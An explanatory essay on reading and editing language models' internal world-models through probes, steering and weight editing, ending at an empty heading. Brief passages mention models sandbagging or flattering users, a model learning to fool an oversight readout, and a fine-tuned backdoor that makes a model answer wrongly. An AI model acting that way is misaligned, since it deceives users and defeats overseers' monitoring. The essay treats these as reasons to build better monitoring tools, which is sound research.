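# Ways to query a model's internal world-model without prompting it

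## What it means to query a world-model, and what prompting leaves out

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one piece at a time. It predicts better if, besides grammar, it tracks who is speaking to whom, what has already happened in a story and which statements are likely to be true. Researchers call whatever represents such things inside the network its world-model. Querying a world-model means examining that representation directly, by measuring or changing the numbers the network computes, rather than typing a question and reading the reply. The methods range from small classifiers that pick out a single fact to language models that describe another model's internal numbers in English. The network being queried is called the target model.

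### From text to activations

The target model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step moves information between positions, so the vector at "it" can take in information from a noun two sentences back, and a feed-forward step then transforms each vector on its own. At the end of the stack, as Andreas explained in *Language Models as World Models* (2024), the model uses the vector at the last position to compute a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. In a chatbot, attention lets a position draw on earlier text but never on later text.

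An activation is the list of numbers at one layer and one token position. Each layer reads a running vector, called the residual stream, and adds its own result to it. In LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open-weight chat model from Meta, the residual stream is 5,120 numbers long at every token.

Few of those 5,120 numbers mean anything to a person on their own. Concepts more often correspond to directions, which are particular mixtures of all 5,120. Multiplying an activation x by a direction θ entry by entry and adding up the products gives x·θ, which measures how far x points along θ. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) used this arithmetic to study how LLaMa2Chat-13B represents its user. They trained probes, small classifiers that compute σ(x·θ), where σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, to estimate the probability that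 the user is, say, an adolescent. Adding a multiple of a direction v to the activation, which gives x + N·v, pushes the network's later computation towards the corresponding concept. Researchers call this steering.

### What counts as a world-model

World-model here means the part of the target model's internal state that represents how things are, as opposed to what to say next. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) turned this idea into a test. In their example, a robot vacuum cleaner's camera turns a living room into input, and a network turns the input into motor commands. The network contains a world-model of the room if a simple function can convert the activations halfway through the computation into a position on a floor plan, and this matches the position a person would mark after looking at the room. In symbols, φ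 = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α, where α is the camera, f₁ is the first half of the network, g is the simple function, and φ maps the room directly to the floor plan.

The test is meaningful only under two conditions. The readout g must be simple, for instance linear, because a powerful readout could compute the floor plan itself. And no equally simple function should be able to extract the floor plan from the raw input, since the network would then have added nothing. Good behaviour alone is not enough to pass the test. A program that looks up every tic-tac-toe position in a table predicts the board perfectly, but Li and colleagues see no point in crediting it with a model of the game.

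Researchers disagree about how much of a world-model large language models have. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell contrasts Ilya Sutskever's view that networks learn a compressed, usable representation of the world from text with Subbarao Kambhampati's view that they succeed through approximate retrieval from memorised training data. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, Mitchell (2025) concluded that strong evidence for world-models in these systems was still missing. She accepted some evidence from small networks that learn a narrow domain, such as the board game Othello, but even there she saw signs of large "bags of heuristics".

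In the best-developed sceptical experiment, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits. It predicted trajectories accurately, even in solar systems it had not seen. They then fine-tuned it on a small set of gravitational forces to test whether it would generalise as Newton's law does. Instead, the forces it predicted implied a nonsensical law of gravity that differed for each slice of the data. Quanta Magazine describes a similar case, in which a model gave nearly perfect directions between points in Manhattan, but its performance collapsed when researchers blocked 1% of the streets at random. The question was still open in 2026. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) accepts that transformers represent game states and geographical coordinates internally,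 but describes them as often reactive rather than truly predictive.

The two camps partly measure different things. Li and colleagues test whether a representation exists inside the network, while Vafa and colleagues test whether the network uses it for a new task. A network could pass the first test and fail the second. If the target model holds many local rules rather than a single map, a readout may be right on text similar to the text it came from and wrong elsewhere. Vafa and colleagues add that several different descriptions of the world may be decodable from the same activations, and an ordinary probe cannot show which of them the network uses.

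### Three kinds of query

Suppose someone asks a chatbot what to buy her teacher as a leaving present. She has not mentioned her age, but the advice may well depend on it.

A read query measures what the target model represents, such as whether it represents the user as a teenager or as an adult on an evening course. Chen and colleagues trained a probe for each of four age bands (under 13, 13 to 17, 18 to 64, and over 64). On 800 conversations held back from training, the probes at the best layer identified the right age band 98% of the time.

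A set query changes that representation to see what follows. Chen and colleagues wrote 30 questions whose answers might depend on age and had the chatbot answer each one twice, steering it towards "older adult" for one answer and "adolescent" for the other. GPT-4 then correctly identified which answer was which in all 30 pairs.

A roll-forward query asks what happens over the next several steps. For example, if the woman goes on to mention her grandchildren, how much does the age estimate change, and what sort of advice is she getting five messages later? Direct methods are scarcest for this kind of query. Li and colleagues deliberately left simulation out of their criteria, and the work that does roll a model forward mostly has the model write out each successive state in words. *From Word to World* (2025) trained language models to predict the next state of text-based environments over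 many turns, and found that they kept a coherent state over long stretches if the training had covered the relevant behaviour and the environment was not too complex. The survey *World Models* (2026) is less encouraging. It reports that language models' errors compound and their accuracy falls substantially as the simulation gets longer.

### What a prompt can and cannot tell

A plain prompt can pose all three kinds of query. "How old do you think I am?" is a read query, "Answer as if I were seventy" is a set query, and "What happens if I click this button?" is a roll-forward query. WebDreamer, a system covered in the *World Models* survey, uses roll-forward prompts. It has a language model describe the likely result of each possible browser action before choosing one, which works better than simply reacting to the page. Prompting also needs no special access or training data, and it can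 be used for any question a person can phrase. However, it is hard to know what the reply is a report of.

Developers first train a network to predict text in general, then train it further to talk like a helpful assistant, and this second stage affects how it replies to a prompt. The forum essay *Taking LLMs Seriously (As Language Models)* gives the example of asking ChatGPT for plausible news articles from 2030. The result might be real extrapolation from patterns in the data, science-fiction tropes, or text that training has shaped to sound helpful, and the user cannot tell which. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, put it more bluntly in a post that Willison (2024) reproduced, saying the user is closer to "asking the average data labeler" than to consulting an AI.

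The reply may also be untrue. Chen and colleagues rejected asking the chatbot to explain itself because language models are highly unreliable about how they reached an answer and often give convincing but spurious reasons. They also point to sycophancy, where a model says what the user seems to want to hear, and sandbagging, where it may give worse answers to users who appear less educated. A user who gets such answers has little reason to trust the chatbot's own explanation of them. A reply can mislead even without intent to deceive. For example, a chatbot trained to avoid commenting on personal traits could decline to guess a user's age while still basing its advice on such a guess.

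A question can also cause the model to form the representation being asked about. Because tokens can attend only to themselves and earlier tokens, a follow-up question doesn't change the activations at earlier positions. It adds new positions, where the model can use the whole conversation to infer something it had not inferred before. If the chatbot replies "probably about sixteen", it may have represented the user as sixteen while choosing a present, or it may have inferred the age only when asked. The reply is the same in both cases, but the age shaped the advice only in the first.

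Chen and colleagues' experiment gives some indication of how large this effect is. Their 98% comes from probes that read the activation at the end of a sentence the researchers appended to the conversation, "I think the age of this user is", so the reading was not entirely free of prompting. A second set of probes read the activation at the end of the user's last message, with no added sentence, and reached 96%. For age, at least, nearly all of the information was already there before the subject came up. The second set also steered better, succeeding on all 30 questions, compared with 90% for the first.

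### Early proposals for other interfaces

The dashboard that Chen and colleagues built is based on an idea from an essay published the previous year, *The System Model and the User Model* (Viégas and Wattenberg, 2023), which argued that a chatbot needs instruments just as a car needs a fuel gauge. The essay proposed a panel beside the conversation with a live display of two parts of the world-model, the User Model, which is the network's representation of the person, and the System Model, which is its representation of itself. Its example of a User Model comes from Portuguese, where a speaker usually has to choose a gender for the person addressed. ChatGPT addressed one user in the masculine until she mentioned wearing a dress, and then switched to the feminine. In English, the same switch could happen without showing in the text. For the System Model, the essay suggested a gauge showing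 whether the network is producing fact or fiction.

They acknowledged that they had run no user studies and had not themselves found specific evidence of either model in a large system. To the objection that language can already express everything, they answered that there may be facts about its own internals that a system "cannot or will not express". They also saw two ways a dashboard could backfire. First, a malicious user could use it to find out faster how to push the chatbot into a harmful state. They thought the benefits outweighed this risk, much as a speedometer is worth having although it tempts some drivers to speed. Second, a model working against people could learn to fool the readout. They had less to offer against this risk, but suggested that people would at least hold information the system could not easily get at, and that a social norm might discourage telling a machine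 its own readings.

Chen and colleagues' prototype, TalkTuner, displays the model's estimates of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, each with a confidence percentage, and lets the user pin any of them to a chosen value. The 19 people who tried it generally liked seeing the internal state, and it helped them notice biased answers. Sixteen of them were students or researchers, so the result is weak evidence about the general public.

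Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), argues in *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* that it should be possible to read a world-model as a whole, not just the few chosen properties a dashboard shows. Ruthenis reasons that planning and every learned habit of action must draw on knowledge about the world, and nobody can say in advance which fact a plan will need. Any part of the system must therefore be able to fetch any concept, which only works if the concepts share a stable format. Anyone who deciphers that format can then read everything stored in it, without hunting for concepts one at a time. The argument also relies on the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that efficient concepts are a feature of the world itself, so different minds tend to arrive at the same ones. If that is right, the contents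 of the world-model should make sense to us.

Ruthenis admits that the evidence from existing models is mixed. When researchers edit a fact in a model's weights, the change often fails to spread to related facts, which is odd if the model keeps its knowledge in one place. Ruthenis explains this by proposing that a unified world-model exists but hasn't been noticed, that it forms only in more capable systems, or some of both. Ruthenis also separates a store of concepts from a simulation engine that uses them to play out scenarios, and concedes that the argument applies much better to the store than to the engine. So even if the argument is right, it gives more reason to expect success with read and set queries than with rolling forward.

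One objection from readers was that the same world can be divided into concepts in many ways. Ruthenis's own example is that people can be grouped by ethnicity or by profession, and neither grouping can be recovered from the other. Depending on its training, a model may contain several rough matches for a human concept, or none. Another reader pointed out that the natural abstraction hypothesis guarantees understanding only of concepts that are natural in this sense, that the model has learned faithfully, and that people can grasp. Trees and dogs probably qualify, but it is much less clear whether "human values" does. A third objection was that knowing an agent's concepts does not reveal its goals, since two agents with identical concepts can want opposite things. Ruthenis accepted this and replied that the plan was to use the concepts as targets when building a new agent. That is fair, but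 it also means that a perfectly legible world-model would not by itself reveal what the present system will do. By September 2025 Ruthenis had changed the plan. *Research Agenda* concedes that we lack the "key" to the encodings of neural networks, and proposes building a separate, symbolic world-model instead.

*Taking LLMs Seriously* proposes changing the form of the network's input while leaving its internals alone. An ordinary model learns one pattern, [context] → [completion], where the context mixes the material with the request. The essay proposes training on [data], [query] → [answer] instead. The data might be a news article and the query "infer the date", or the data a date and the query "infer the text". Training would then enforce consistency between queries. Summarising and elaborating should roughly undo each other. Asking twice for "father" should match asking once for "paternal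 grandfather", and "father of" should get the same answers as "male parent". The essay calls this last property paraphrase invariance, and it would let users focus on what they are asking rather than how they word it.

A commenter doubted that queries can be inverted in general, because a date fixes the day of the week and the phase of the moon, but "Saturday, last quarter" does not fix a date. The essay calls for probabilities, though, so the correct inverse is a distribution over all the dates that fit, which weakens the objection. The essay acknowledges a greater limitation, which is that nobody would know which heuristics inside the network were producing the answers. The answer to a request for news from 2030 could still draw on science fiction. Separating data from query would remove some of the assistant's trained manner and much of the dependence on wording, but it would not show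 whether the network had represented the answer before the query arrived.

### Five questions for any method

Anyone choosing among these interfaces needs the same few facts about each. The age probe shows what the answers look like.

- What access does the method require? Chen and colleagues needed white-box access, meaning the ability to see and change the model's activations and not only its text. That is why they worked on an open model.
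- What preparation does it take? For age alone, they generated 4,000 conversations in which GPT-3.5 and LLaMa2Chat played users of a given age.
- Which questions can it take? The probe chooses among four age bands. It has nothing to offer on whether the user is tired, or lying about her age.
- How does anyone check an answer? The 98% measures agreement with the age that the role-playing model was told to portray. GPT-4, reading the same conversations, agreed with those labels only 88% of the time, so the probe may partly have learned how language models imitate teenagers. The steering test is a separate check, because it shows that the direction affects what the chatbot says.
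- What else does it disturb? When a user asked about travelling to Hawaii, the chatbot offered both direct and connecting flights. Chen and colleagues then set its representation of the user to low socioeconomic status, and it stated that no direct flights existed.

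## Probes: reading a game board and the facts of a story

Chen and colleagues had to take their labels for a single fact, the user's age, from role-played conversations. A board game involves many more facts, and a short program can work out each one exactly, so it is a good test of whether a probe can recover a whole scene from a network's activations.

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) uses Othello, in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 grid. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line, and the trapped discs change colour. The state of the board therefore depends on all the earlier moves, but a list of those moves does not show it directly.

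### A board the network never saw

The network they trained, Othello-GPT, has eight layers and activations of 512 numbers. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc (the four central squares are full from the start). The larger of the two training sets held 20 million games of random legal moves, and the only task was to predict the next token. The researchers didn't tell the network the rules, that a board existed, or that C4 lies next to C5. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorisation cannot explain this, because a version trained only on games that began with three of the four possible opening moves still made illegal predictions just 0.02% of the time.

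To find out whether the network had worked out the board, Li and colleagues ran games through it, saved the activation after each move and labelled it with the true contents of each square. They trained a probe on 80% of these pairs and tested it on the rest. The linear version is

p(x) = softmax(Wx)

where x is the activation and W is a table of learned weights, with one row of 512 numbers for each possible answer: empty, black or white. Multiplying x by each row gives three scores. Softmax turns them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Training adjusts W until the probabilities fit the labels, and leaves the target model's own weights alone. With only two possible answers, the formula reduces to the σ(x·θ) of the age probe.

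The linear probe's error rate never fell below 20%, not much better than the roughly 27% it had on a network with random weights. A probe with one hidden layer, softmax(W₁ ReLU(W₂x)), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, got only 1.7% of squares wrong at the seventh layer. Its error rate on the random network was above 25%, so the probe's own computation can't fully explain its accuracy on the trained network.

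They then edited the board. Suppose E6 holds a white disc. The researchers calculated which small change to the activation would move the probe's answer towards black, and applied it repeatedly:

x′ ← x − α ∂L/∂x

Here L measures how far the probe's output is from the desired board, and α is the step size. Later layers bring in unedited information from earlier moves, so they repeated the edit at each layer from the fourth onwards. If the network uses its internal board, its predictions should now match the moves that are legal with a black disc on E6.

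The network's predictions changed to closely match the edited board. Over 1,000 test positions, the predictions made without the edit differed from the edited board's legal moves by 2.68 squares on average, counting both illegal moves predicted and legal moves missed. With the edit, they differed by 0.12. On another 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce, where a network that relied on remembered sequences would have had none to use, the average error fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

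The linear probe had failed because of how the squares were labelled. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) relabelled them as "mine", "yours" and "empty", from the point of view of the player about to move. A linear probe reached 99.6% accuracy with these labels, compared with about 75% for black and white. The direction that represents "mine" corresponds to black on one move and white on the next, so no single direction can represent "black" throughout the game.

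Editing also became simpler. Nanda and colleagues flipped a disc by adding a multiple of the "mine" direction at each layer, with no repeated optimisation, and got an average of 0.10 errors. Erasing a disc by adding the "empty" direction left 0.02 errors. The linear result is better evidence for a world-model than the original one, since a linear probe is less able to compute the board state itself. A failed probe can also mislead. The linear probes of 2022 failed because they looked for black and white discs instead of "mine" and "yours", but it was natural to conclude at the time that the board had no simple linear form.

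From about move 30, halfway through the game, Nanda and colleagues often found the legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board, which suggests that the network does not always compute the board first and then the moves. They suggest that simpler rules are enough once few squares remain, which fits Mitchell's suspicion of "bags of heuristics". But the board still has an effect at this stage, because editing it in endgames gave an average of only 0.112 errors, so the network seems to use both the board and the simpler rules.

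*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) repeated the Othello work with seven language models, including LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. It reports up to 99% accuracy at recovering the board without supervision, and similar board features across all seven models. This suggests that the Othello-GPT result was not specific to one architecture, though the evidence still comes only from a game with 64 squares and fixed rules.

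### Who is the nurse?

Ordinary text has no fixed board with a known list of squares. Belinda Li, Maxwell Nye and Jacob Andreas worked around this in an early attempt, *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021), by using small worlds. They tested propositions about coloured liquids in beakers and objects in a text adventure, using the activations of two language models, BART and T5. They specified which tokens to look at for each beaker.

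*Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) describes a method for assembling propositions from parts. Its world has 60 names, 16 countries, 41 foods and 14 occupations, which makes 4,260 possible facts of the form "this person lives here", "eats this" or "works as that". Training a separate probe for each fact would be impractical. The method needs only one direction per word, 131 in all, plus a way to tell which words belong together.

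Take their example, "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist." The target model, Tulu-2-13b, is a 40-layer chat model based on Llama 2.

Feng and colleagues first apply a set of probes to each token's activation at layer 20, with one probe for names, one for occupations and so on. Each probe has a direction u for every value it can return, such as "nurse". It returns the value whose u has the largest dot product with the activation Z, or nothing if every score is below a threshold. To get the direction for "nurse", they average the activations for passages that mention a nurse and subtract the average over all occupations. The name probe finds Greg and Laura, and the occupation probe finds nurse and physicist.

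That leaves open who has which job. An earlier paper, *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2024), found that activations also contain a binding vector, which works like a matching tag. The activations at "Greg" and "nurse" share one tag and those at "Laura" and "physicist" share another, regardless of what the words mean.

To locate the tags, Feng and colleagues use passages such as "John lives in Spain. Mary lives in Singapore. Therefore, John lives in". They move both people's binding vectors to the midpoint between them, so the model has no way to tell who lives where. Then they add a small vector x to the name and another, y, to the country, and measure F(x, y), the average probability of the correct answer. A matching pair of tags should help only when both are present. The matrix of second derivatives ∂²F/∂x∂y picks out such combinations, and a standard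 decomposition of it, H = USVᵀ, ranks them by strength. The top 50 directions, out of 5,120 dimensions, are enough. The binding score for two tokens s and t is then

d(s, t) = Zₛᵀ U S² Uᵀ Zₜ

which compares their layer-15 activations along those 50 directions only, giving the strongest ones most weight.

Finally, the method pairs each attribute with the name that scores highest. Since "nurse" scores higher with "Greg" than with "Laura", and occupations belong to the relation WorksAs, the output is WorksAs(Greg, nurse). The same step gives WorksAs(Laura, physicist).

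Feng and colleagues trained the probes on 512 fixed-template passages that each gave two people's countries, foods and occupations. They tested the probes on short stories that GPT-3.5 wrote from the same kind of facts, and on Spanish translations of those stories. For comparison, they prompted the model with direct questions about each person. The score below is the Jaccard index, the number of propositions in both the answer and the truth divided by the number in either.

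| Passages | Prompting | Propositional probes |
|---|---|---|
| English template | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| English stories | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Spanish stories | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| English stories after "Always answer the opposite." | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Spanish stories, model trained to answer wrongly in Spanish | 0.00 | 0.68 |

On ordinary text, prompting works as well as the probes or better. The gap is wider when only passages with all six facts correct are counted. Prompting got all six right in 93% of English stories and 40% of Spanish ones, compared with 55% and 26% for the probes. The food probe was especially weak in Spanish.

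The last two rows show why probes are worth using. In the first, an instruction to answer the opposite halves the accuracy of prompting but doesn't change the accuracy of the probes. The instruction comes before the story, so it could have changed how the model represented the people in it, but apparently it didn't. In the second, the researchers fine-tuned the model to give wrong answers about Spanish text, to simulate a backdoor that an attacker might plant. Its answers were then entirely wrong, but the probes still recovered most of the facts. However, the share of Spanish passages for which they got every fact right dropped from 26% to 9%.

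Both tests are fairly favorable to the probes. A model told to answer the opposite has to keep track of the truth in order to reverse it, and a short fine-tuning run on wrong answers is unlikely to change how the model reads a story. Gender bias is a less artificial test. Feng and colleagues wrote passages that stated, for example, that a nurse was male and a CEO female, then either asked the model for the CEO's gender or compared the binding scores of "CEO" with "male" and "female". Both the question and the probe gave better results when the passage fitted the stereotype, but the probe was much less biased. Some of the bias evidently enters while the model is forming its representation of the passage, so reading that representation cannot remove it. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) repeats this comparison with a different method of reading bindings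 and reports more reliable results than Feng and colleagues' method.

The method is also limited to words on its lists and to three kinds of facts. When a passage mentions three people, the binding score does not clearly separate the second from the third. The facts in these stories also never change. If Greg resigned in the third sentence, the probes would have no rule for removing his job, and Feng and colleagues leave such changes to future work.

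That may be hard to fix, because there may be no single place to find an up-to-date list of facts. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) describes probing Llama-3.1-70B, a much larger model, as it processed passages about objects moving between seven boxes. The final token did not consistently encode the contents of all the boxes. Someone probing for the current state of a story may have to collect it from many token positions.

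### Is this statement true?

A more ambitious probe would detect whether the model represents a given statement as true. In principle, it would work on any topic. People can label statements such as "Paris is in France", but they can't label the ones where the probe would be most useful, because they don't know the answers themselves.

Contrast-consistent search, which Burns and colleagues proposed in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), does without labels. It takes a set of yes-or-no questions and writes each one out twice, once with the answer "Yes" (x⁺) and once with "No" (x⁻). Whatever the right answers are, exactly one statement in each pair is true. The method therefore looks for a direction whose probabilities p fit that pattern, by minimising

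[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

summed over all the pairs. The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The second prevents the probe from answering 0.5 to everything. Nothing in the formula says which end of the direction means "true", so a person has to settle that afterwards.

The weakness is that features other than truth also fit the pattern. Farquhar and colleagues proved this in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), and argued that the method finds whichever feature is most prominent in the activations. For example, a probe could depend only on whether the question mentions an animal. If it does, the probe gives 1 to the "Yes" version and 0 to the "No" version, and if it doesn't, the probe gives 0 to "Yes" and 1 to "No". Both terms of the formula are then exactly zero, as they would be for a perfect truth probe. Whether the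 search would find such a probe depends on how strongly the model represents that combination of animal mention and answer, and the method doesn't guarantee that the model represents truth more strongly.

The most prominent difference within each pair is the word "Yes" or "No" itself, so the original method first subtracts each group's average activation. But *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that the next most prominent feature need not be knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues expect later unsupervised methods to have the same problem, for instance when a text features a character with false beliefs and the probe has to distinguish what the character thinks from what the model represents as true. I think this objection rules out treating a consistent direction as a truth detector without further checks.

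Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal have since tested whether probe readings stay consistent when harmful and safe statements are turned into their opposites (*Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*).

Probes trained on labelled statements avoid this problem. In large models, a direction computed from the average difference in activations between true and false statements often separates the two on topics outside its training data, and pushing activations along it can make a model treat a false statement as true. But the separation weakens as the wording becomes less like typical training text, even if the meaning stays the same, so a low score could mean that a sentence is false or just oddly phrased.

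It is also unclear what a probe would be detecting. The forum post *still no lie detector for llms* argues that whether language models have beliefs is largely an empirical question. It also suggests that tracking the truth will often help a system do other things well. That is a reason to keep looking for beliefs, but not to assume that any particular probe has found one.

### Probes in deployed systems

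The probes that companies run on live traffic have an easier task than detecting deception. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed the probes that Google DeepMind now runs in its public Gemini models. Labels for this task are much easier to get than labels for deception, because a person can judge whether a prompt is a request for help with an attack.

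The simplest version computes a score w·x at every token and averages the scores over the prompt. This adds little computation because the model has to compute the activations anyway. Kramár and colleagues report that their best probes cost less than one ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model doing the same job, with comparable accuracy. They got the best results when the probe classified the clear cases and passed the uncertain ones, about 8% of prompts, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This combination made fewer errors than either did alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost of using Flash for every prompt.

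Averaging works poorly on long prompts, where thousands of harmless tokens can outweigh one harmful request. Training on long prompts would help but costs more than ten times as much. Kramár and colleagues instead changed the formula to use the highest-scoring tokens or short stretches of text, which made probes trained on short prompts work better on long ones. Their techniques did not significantly reduce the success rate of attackers who keep adjusting their prompts until one gets through.

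### From readable to used

In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to check whether a probe has simply learned the task itself. The researcher gives each word an arbitrary label, trains the same kind of probe on these labels, and compares the results. If the probe learns the arbitrary labels almost as well as the real ones, its accuracy is weak evidence about the model. The random network in the Othello experiment serves a similar purpose, and so does a test in which Feng and colleagues replaced their 50 binding directions with random ones. With the random directions, the share of template passages with every fact correct fell from 97% to zero.

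Even a probe that passes may be reading information the model never uses. Jin and Rinard (2024) point out in *Latent Causal Probing* that these experiments are still difficult to design and interpret soundly. They partly addressed this by using a synthetic grid world, where they knew exactly which hidden facts had produced the text. For most purposes, the practical test is to change the representation and see whether the output changes accordingly.

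The Othello board and the binding vectors both pass that test. When Feng and colleagues swapped the 50-dimensional component between two names, the model answered as if the two people had exchanged countries. The swap also worked for a third person, although the researchers had found the directions using passages about two people.

### The map of Manhattan

A model can pass these tests in one setting without having a coherent picture of its world. The best-known evidence against such a picture comes from the Manhattan taxi experiment in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained networks on sequences of turns between a starting point and a destination, using shortest routes, noisy versions of those routes, or random walks. The best network made legal turns about 99% of the time, but the street map they reconstructed from its routes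 looked little like Manhattan.

They also proposed a test that needs no access to activations. If two partial routes reach the same intersection and have the same destination, the network should accept the same continuations after both. If it doesn't, it isn't treating them as leading to the same place. The networks did poorly on this test and on another that forced them to take detours.

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) re-examined the network trained on random walks. They averaged its activations at each intersection to get a direction for that intersection. For 99.6% of intersections, these directions identified the taxi's position with at least 90% accuracy. They then "teleported" the taxi by subtracting the direction for its current position and adding the direction for another intersection. In 93% of 200 test cases, the network chose a turn that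 was correct from the new position, compared with 8% when they used random intersections.

The network had a map and used it, and Beckmann and colleagues trace its failures to how it stores that map. Directions for 4,516 intersections share a small part of the activation space, so they overlap. The signal for the true position weakens far from the destination and late in a long ride, and the signal for a wrong intersection can then exceed it. Adding the correct position back after every move raised the share of rides without an illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the share of successful detours from 63.1% to 71.9%. These gains support their explanation, but more than a quarter of detours still failed.

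Their results also show how much depends on the training data:

| Training data | Intersections readable | Streets recovered | Rides with no illegal turn | Detours completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 12.7% | 23.5% | 71.7% | 0.0% |
| Noisy shortest routes | 17.1% | 12.2% | 74.7% | 0.2% |
| Random walks | 99.6% | 89.2% | 91.5% | 63.1% |

The original verdict looks right for the first two networks. The third had a good internal map but sometimes lost track of its position. A narrower network trained on random walks did better still, completing 77.5% of detours. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Jayden Teoh and colleagues, 2025) had introduced a training method that also makes a network predict its own next internal state. When Beckmann and colleagues tested this method on a network of the same narrow size, the share of streets they could recover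 rose from 81.9% to 94.8%.

These findings do not resolve the question raised by Vafa and colleagues' planetary-orbit experiment, which tested transfer. Beckmann and colleagues studied one city with a finite number of intersections and fixed streets, and did not test whether their network could apply its map to a new task.

A direction that works almost perfectly for a read query can still be a poor choice for a set query. In the taxi network, a trained linear probe identified the current intersection with 98.1% accuracy, almost as well as the averaged directions. But when Beckmann and colleagues used the probe's directions to move the taxi, they succeeded at most 59% of the time.

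One of their experiments comes close to a roll-forward query. They inserted the direction for an intersection, fed the network a turn, and checked which intersection's direction grew the most. It was the correct next intersection for 76.6% of streets. They tested only single steps. If errors were independent, five steps in a row would all be correct about a quarter of the time.

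## Weight editing: moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome

Flipping an Othello disc, teleporting a taxi and steering a chatbot all change activations, so their effects end with that run of the network. To make a set query last, researchers change the weights, the numbers that the network learned in training and applies to every text. To find out what the target model would conclude if the Eiffel Tower stood in Rome, a researcher can write that location into the weights, then ask about travel, nearby sights or the Paris skyline.

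The best-known method is Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022). ROME treats a fact as a subject (the Eiffel Tower), a relation (is located in) and an object (Paris), and replaces the object. Before editing, Meng and colleagues looked for where the network retrieves such facts.

### Causal tracing

Their technique, causal tracing, runs the network three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it should complete with "Seattle".

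1. In the clean run, the researchers save every activation.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" before the first layer, and the network will probably get the city wrong.
3. In the restored run, they add the noise again but put back one saved activation, at one layer and one token. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that activation carried information the answer depended on.

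The effect of restoring an activation is the probability of the right answer in the third run minus its probability in the second. Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single activation at layer 15, on the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring only the feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

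Meng and colleagues concluded that when the network reaches the end of a subject's name, feed-forward steps in the middle layers add what it has learned about that subject to the residual stream. Attention in later layers then carries the relevant part to the end of the prompt. Thibodeau points out in the forum post *But is it really in Rome?* that the network hasn't yet read "is located in" when it reaches the word "Tower", so it must retrieve several facts about the tower at once and select the location afterwards.

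### The rank-one update

The first half of a feed-forward step turns the incoming activation into a long vector k, called the key. The second half multiplies k by a weight matrix W and adds the result, the value v = Wk, to the residual stream. Meng and colleagues treat W as a lookup table in which the key for "Eiffel Tower" retrieves a value that includes Paris. ROME alters W in one layer so that the same key retrieves a value that includes Rome.

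To get the key, k\*, they run the network on the tower's name after 50 different snippets of random text and average the results, so that the edit does not depend on what comes before the name. To get the new value, v\*, they search by gradient descent for a vector that makes "Rome" the likely answer when it replaces the layer's output at "Tower". The search also penalises any change in how the network completes "Eiffel Tower is a", because the tower should move without becoming something else. The new matrix is

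Ŵ = W + (v\* − Wk\*) (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ k\*)

where C = KKᵀ and the columns of K are keys collected from Wikipedia text. The added matrix is a single column multiplied by a single row, which is what "rank-one" means. Multiplying Ŵ by k\* gives exactly v\*. For any other key k, the output moves by

(v\* − Wk\*) × (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

This is the same push towards Rome, scaled by how closely k matches the tower's key. The fraction is 1 for the Eiffel Tower and should be near zero for an unrelated subject, so the edit has almost no effect unless the text produces a key like the tower's.

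To test ROME, Meng and colleagues compiled CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false facts. On 7,500 of them in GPT-2 XL, the edit made the false answer more probable than the true one almost every time for the original wording, and 96.4% of the time for paraphrases. For similar subjects that should have kept the old answer, that answer remained more probable 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer worked just as often on the original wording, but only 40.4% of the similar subjects kept their answer. The test is fairly easy to pass, though, because the new answer only has to be more probable than the old one and need not be what the model would write.

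### Which answers change

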